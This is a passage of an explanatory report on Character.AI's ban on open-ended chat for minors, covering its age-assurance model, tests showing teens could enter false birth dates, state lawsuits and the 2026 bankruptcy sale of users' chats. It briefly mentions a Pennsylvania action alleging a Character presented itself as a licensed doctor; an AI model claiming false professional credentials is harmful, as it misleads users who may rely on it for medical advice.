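Character.AI said the AI Safety Lab would be an independent nonprofit that developed new safety methods for AI entertainment. Anand told TechCrunch that many people in the industry were working on AI for coding and other uses, but too few on the safety of AI for entertainment. His concern was reasonable, because a filter designed for an office assistant will work poorly in a role-playing app. According to Engadget's *Character.AI to ban teens from talking to its chatbots*, the company hoped that other firms, researchers and academics would use the Lab to share what they had learned.

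The Lab's independence was mostly a promise. Character.AI would fund it, at least at first, and its own employees would be the first staff. Anand told The Verge that he wanted "an industry partnership, not a Character entity", and that he would name outside partners in the coming weeks or months. In his interviews with The Verge, Mashable and TechCrunch, he gave no budget and named no director or board. Reports differed on whether the Lab existed yet. Engadget wrote that the company "has founded" it, while MLex's *Character.AI to introduce age assurance, block under-18s from general chat* (2025) described the company as still establishing it.

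Later news coverage gives no sign that the Lab ever opened. As of December 2026, no partners, staff or published research had come to light. The Lab may still exist on paper, since a nonprofit can register with a state and file tax returns without attracting attention. Its prospects are poor in any case. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reported that Character.AI entered Chapter 11 bankruptcy, in which a company reorganises or sells itself under court supervision, in October 2026. A company selling its assets to pay creditors is unlikely to start funding a research institute.

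In May 2026 Common Sense Media launched the similarly named Youth AI Safety Institute to test AI products that children use, publish the results widely and set safety standards. The broadcaster KRDO described it as both "industry-backed" and independent, so it too has to show that its funders do not influence its findings. But it began inside an established nonprofit that had already given Character.AI its worst rating, and outsiders can check its work if it publishes its test results as promised. Character.AI had spoken of companies and academics sharing insights through the Lab, which they could do without publishing an unfavourable result about any product.

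## Age checks, gaps in the ban and the sale of the company

Character.AI could block open-ended chat only for users it identified as minors, and teenagers could lie about their birth dates. The company therefore announced an age assurance system on the same day it announced the ban. Age assurance means estimating or verifying users' ages rather than relying only on what they report.

### How the age checks worked

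A user who gave an age under 18 lost open-ended chat without further checks. For everyone else, Character.AI used a model it had built to estimate whether the user was a minor. According to The Verge, the model used information about which Characters a person chose to talk with and other information from the service and outside sources. It assessed existing accounts as well as new ones.

If the model classified an account as probably belonging to a minor, the company moved the user to the more restrictive under-18 model or, after the cutoff in November 2025, ended the user's open-ended chat. An adult who was wrongly flagged could appeal through Persona, an outside company that verifies identities, by showing a government ID, for example. Anand, then the chief executive, told TechCrunch that the company would use facial recognition and ID checks if its other tools failed.

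This design spared most adults from showing an identity document, which is its main advantage over checking everyone at sign-up. But the model judges users by their behaviour, and a new account provides very little to go on. A teenager who signed up with a false birth date might therefore chat for some time before the model had enough evidence to flag the account.

The age checks also reduced users' privacy. Some people tell Characters things they would not want linked to their names, and an adult mistakenly flagged as a minor had to identify themselves to keep chatting. Persona handled the documents, so Character.AI, which held the intimate chats, did not also have to collect passports. Adults still had to trust a second company, and those who had no ID or were unwilling to show one could lose the service. Users who were never asked for ID also lost some privacy, because the model examined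 whom they talked to.

### Missed minors and wrongly flagged adults

An age model can miss a minor or flag an adult. A hypothetical example shows how the two errors add up. Suppose a service has 20 million users, of whom 10% are minors, and its model catches 90% of the minors but wrongly flags 5% of the adults:

| | Minors | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as minors | 1,800,000 | 900,000 |
| Not flagged | 200,000 | 17,100,000 |
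| Total | 2,000,000 | 18,000,000 |

The model correctly classifies 19 in 20 adults, but a third of the 2.7 million accounts it flags belong to adults. Adults outnumber minors nine to one, so a small error rate among them produces many mistakes. The model also misses 200,000 minors, who keep access to open-ended chat. The company could catch more of them by flagging accounts on weaker evidence, but it would then send more adults to Persona.

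The result also depends on the share of users who are minors, which nobody outside Character.AI knew. If that share were 20% in the example, the same model would miss twice as many minors (400,000), but adults would make up only about 18% of the flagged accounts.

Character.AI's announcement of the system gave no error rates. Appeals would have given the company at least a rough count of the adults its model wrongly flagged as minors. Minors who passed as adults would have been much harder to count because they had good reason not to report the error. To estimate how many it missed, the company would have needed to establish the true ages of a sample of users whom the model had accepted as adults.

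### Tests and allegations after the ban

The television programme *60 Minutes* tried the new system in December 2025, about two weeks after the cutoff. Its journalists found it easy to lie about their age and reach the adult version, where they could chat freely. When they told a Character that they wanted to die, a link to mental health resources appeared, but they could close it and keep chatting.

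The test showed that users could still get access on their first visit by entering a false birth date. It did not measure how often the model later identified real teenagers. The journalists were presumably adults, so a model that classified users by their behaviour might have been right to let them stay. A better test would follow accounts used by teenagers, with their parents' consent, and record how many the company had flagged after a day, a week and a month.

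Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character.AI and its two founders in state court on 8 January 2026. It was the first state action against an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). The complaint goes well beyond the ban, alleging that the company failed to verify ages effectively, misled parents about the risks and processed children's data without verifiable parental consent. Kentucky asked for civil penalties, the surrender of profits and an injunction that could force the company to change the service, according to State AG Report's *Kentucky AG Moves to Shut Down Unsafe AI Chats*.

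The Kentucky Attorney General alleged that children could still get past the age checks and "easily access open-ended chats" by entering a false birth date or using other workarounds, but that passage of the complaint cites no test or figures. Elsewhere, such as in alleging that the company and its founders had acted as a single enterprise, Kentucky used the phrase "upon information and belief", which lawyers often use for claims they believe but cannot yet prove. It stated the claim about age checks without that qualification, but this does not make the claim better supported. The *60 Minutes* test is stronger evidence, and it supports the allegation about false birth dates.

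On 14 October 2026, two days after Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, 40 attorneys general sent the bankruptcy court a notice of their concerns. They wrote that the ban protected only minors whom the company correctly identified, and that users could get around it. The states that had investigated the company listed insufficient age assurance among the possible violations they had found, according to Bot Mutiny. Their claim deserves more weight than a bare allegation because state investigators can demand internal documents. But the notice was not a lawsuit, and no court had tested its claims. Some of the outside evidence it cited was also too old to show whether the company's age checks were adequate. Common Sense Media's assessment dates from April 2025, before the company had any age checks.

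Character.AI's general answer to its critics was that the ban and the age checks were "extraordinary steps" and in many respects "more conservative than our peers", as quoted by Giella in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. In 2026 it published another safety post, describing new measures meant to direct users who expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm to support, strengthen the monitoring of conversations and let users block one another. These measures did not depend on knowing a user's age, so they could help a teenager who had slipped past the age checks. As Giella summarised them, however, they did nothing to make the checks more accurate.

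### The dispute over Stories

Users whom the company identified as minors could still use Stories, the guided format that replaced chat. The Kentucky Attorney General argued that this made the ban incomplete, alleging in the complaint that minors could use Stories to set up scenarios between Characters that depicted "explicit and romantic relationships and violence". The 40 attorneys general also objected that the restrictions on chat did not apply to Stories.

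Stories addressed the company's stated reason for the ban, which concerned free conversation. Kentucky's complaint was instead about content, and a story with fixed choices can still be sexual or violent if the filters let it through. Tests in 2025 had found many failures in the filters on teenagers' accounts. However, the passage in the complaint gives no example of an explicit story. Romance and violence are also common in novels written for teenagers, so their presence in Stories would not by itself show that the format was unsafe. The allegation of explicit content is more serious. Researchers could easily test it by opening accounts registered to minors and running several hundred stories in different genres, then publish the results, much as ParentsTogether Action did with chat.

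The company could also loosen its limits on Stories. If a later version let teenagers type their own lines, it would be hard to distinguish from open-ended chat.

### A ban that a buyer could reverse

The ban was voluntary, and the attorneys general pointed out in October 2026 that it "could be rolled back at any time, including by a purchaser". Bot Mutiny reported that the states had tried to negotiate binding terms with the company before the bankruptcy, but that the two sides "could not reach agreement".

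The company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 and asked to sell substantially all its assets "free and clear" of claims against them, according to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Buyers like this kind of sale because they can acquire a business without most of its old debts and lawsuits, and creditors benefit because buyers will pay more. The states were concerned that the safety measures could also be lost in the sale.

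They asked that any buyer accept conditions, including:

- age assurance that did not rely only on self-declared birth dates
- restrictions on minors' open-ended chats
- the removal of Characters that claimed to be therapists, doctors or lawyers
- safeguards for users in crisis
- a chance for all users to delete their data before a sale
- a bar on training models with chats beyond the uses to which users and parents had validly agreed

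The condition about false professionals stemmed from an action that Pennsylvania's medical board brought in May 2026, alleging that a Character presented itself as a licensed doctor. The first two conditions would have legally required the next owner to follow much of the voluntary policy.

On 5 November the company filed a template contract for bidders. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found that it contained none of the nine conditions the states had set. The template also provided that objections or investigations by attorneys general would not count as a "material adverse effect", a setback to a business that can let a buyer withdraw from a deal.

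Disney had already offered $20 million for a non-exclusive licence to some of the company's technology, although in 2025 it had demanded that Character.AI remove Disney characters, which it said were in some cases sexually exploitative and dangerous to children. Disney did not want the app, so the future of the ban depended on whoever bought it.

That bidder was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed in Delaware on 13 November. The next day, Character.AI chose it as the "stalking horse", the bidder whose offer sets the minimum price at an auction. Smirks and Pangs offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on some liabilities. Its financial backer remained secret until Character.AI named the New York investment firm Octave Advisors, and the judge then approved Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder, according to Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never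 sell’ data, AGs say*.

The signed contract, dated 16 November, mentioned age assurance and minors only in Character.AI's statements about its own conduct, which would expire when the sale closed. Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the buyer committed to no privacy or safety rules after the closing. The contract also called for a court order that would protect the buyer from liability for users' earlier conversations and impose no duties the buyer had not agreed to. If the judge had added a ban on chat for minors against the buyer's wishes, the buyer might have been able to withdraw from the sale.

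### The objection to selling users' chats

The states' second worry was the chats themselves. The planned sale covered users' conversations, including those on accounts registered to minors, along with IP addresses, location-related data and the risk scores the company had given to users it flagged, according to *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026).

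Many users had reason to think their chats were private. The Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies quoted a Character describing itself as a "safe, confidential space". Smalley (2026), in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*, reported that the same office called the company's privacy policy "ambiguous" about whether it could sell chat histories. The wording mattered because bankruptcy law gives personal data extra protection when a company has promised not to transfer it. The attorneys general quoted a line from the policy: "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." Bot Mutiny argued that the policy allowed a transfer. Both could be right, since a company can promise not to trade in its users' data while reserving the right to transfer it with the whole business.

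On 18 November the Justice Department's office appointed a consumer privacy ombudsman, Lucy Thomson, to advise the judge. Later that month 42 attorneys general formally objected to the sale, arguing that state law barred the company from selling users' personal information, particularly chats people wrote as minors. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), the buyer would not have to honour requests to delete data and could resell it without telling users or the court. The coalition also argued that any sale of the platform had to preserve the protections that users have under state laws on consumer protection and companion chatbots.

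The states also asked for language models trained on sensitive data to be excluded from the sale. Bryan Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, supported the request because a model can retain personal details after its owner deletes the original chats. The request had some precedent, since in 2022 the Federal Trade Commission made WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, destroy models built with personal information that its Kurbo programme had collected from children under 13. Doing the same at Character.AI would have been harder, because the company would have had to establish which models were trained on which users' data, and destroying the models would have left it with much less to sell. However, the states noted in their filings that Character.AI had told its proposed buyer it kept records of where the transferred training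 data came from and which consents applied.

### The December auction

Character.AI announced on 2 December that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid of "over $32 million in cash and other valuable consideration" (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won its licence for $20 million. As of 5 December the court had not approved either deal. The judge was due to consider them on 7 and 8 December, and Character.AI expected to complete the sales at the end of the month.

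Character.AI rejected the description of the deal as a sale of data. It said the buyer would keep running the service, and chat histories would move with it so that users could keep their accounts. It also said no accounts of users under 18, or data associated with them, would transfer. The attorneys general had asked that at least children's conversations be excluded, so on this point the announced terms came closer to what they wanted.

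The exclusion depends on the same age checks that decided who lost open-ended chat. If a 14-year-old signed up as an adult and the model never detected it, the company would presumably treat the account as an adult's and transfer it. The company also did not say whether it would remove chats written by children who had since become adults, such as someone who was 15 in early 2023 and had turned 18 by the end of 2026. The attorneys general had specifically objected to selling those chats. The announcement listed the AI models among the assets sold but did not address what they might have learned from minors.

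The buyer said it was committed to maintaining Character.AI's "high safety and privacy standards". The announcement did not mention the ban on open-ended chat or the age checks. Excluding minors' accounts from the sale would not stop the new owner from changing the rules to let teenagers open new ones.

The new owner would have some reasons to keep the ban. Its protection from claims over old conversations would not cover new ones, and the lawsuits had shown how expensive such claims could be. State laws on companion chatbots would apply to any operator, and dozens of attorneys general were already watching Character.AI. But the owner would also have a financial reason to relax the ban, because it would need to earn back more than $32 million from a service that had gone bankrupt, and teenagers had been among its keenest users.
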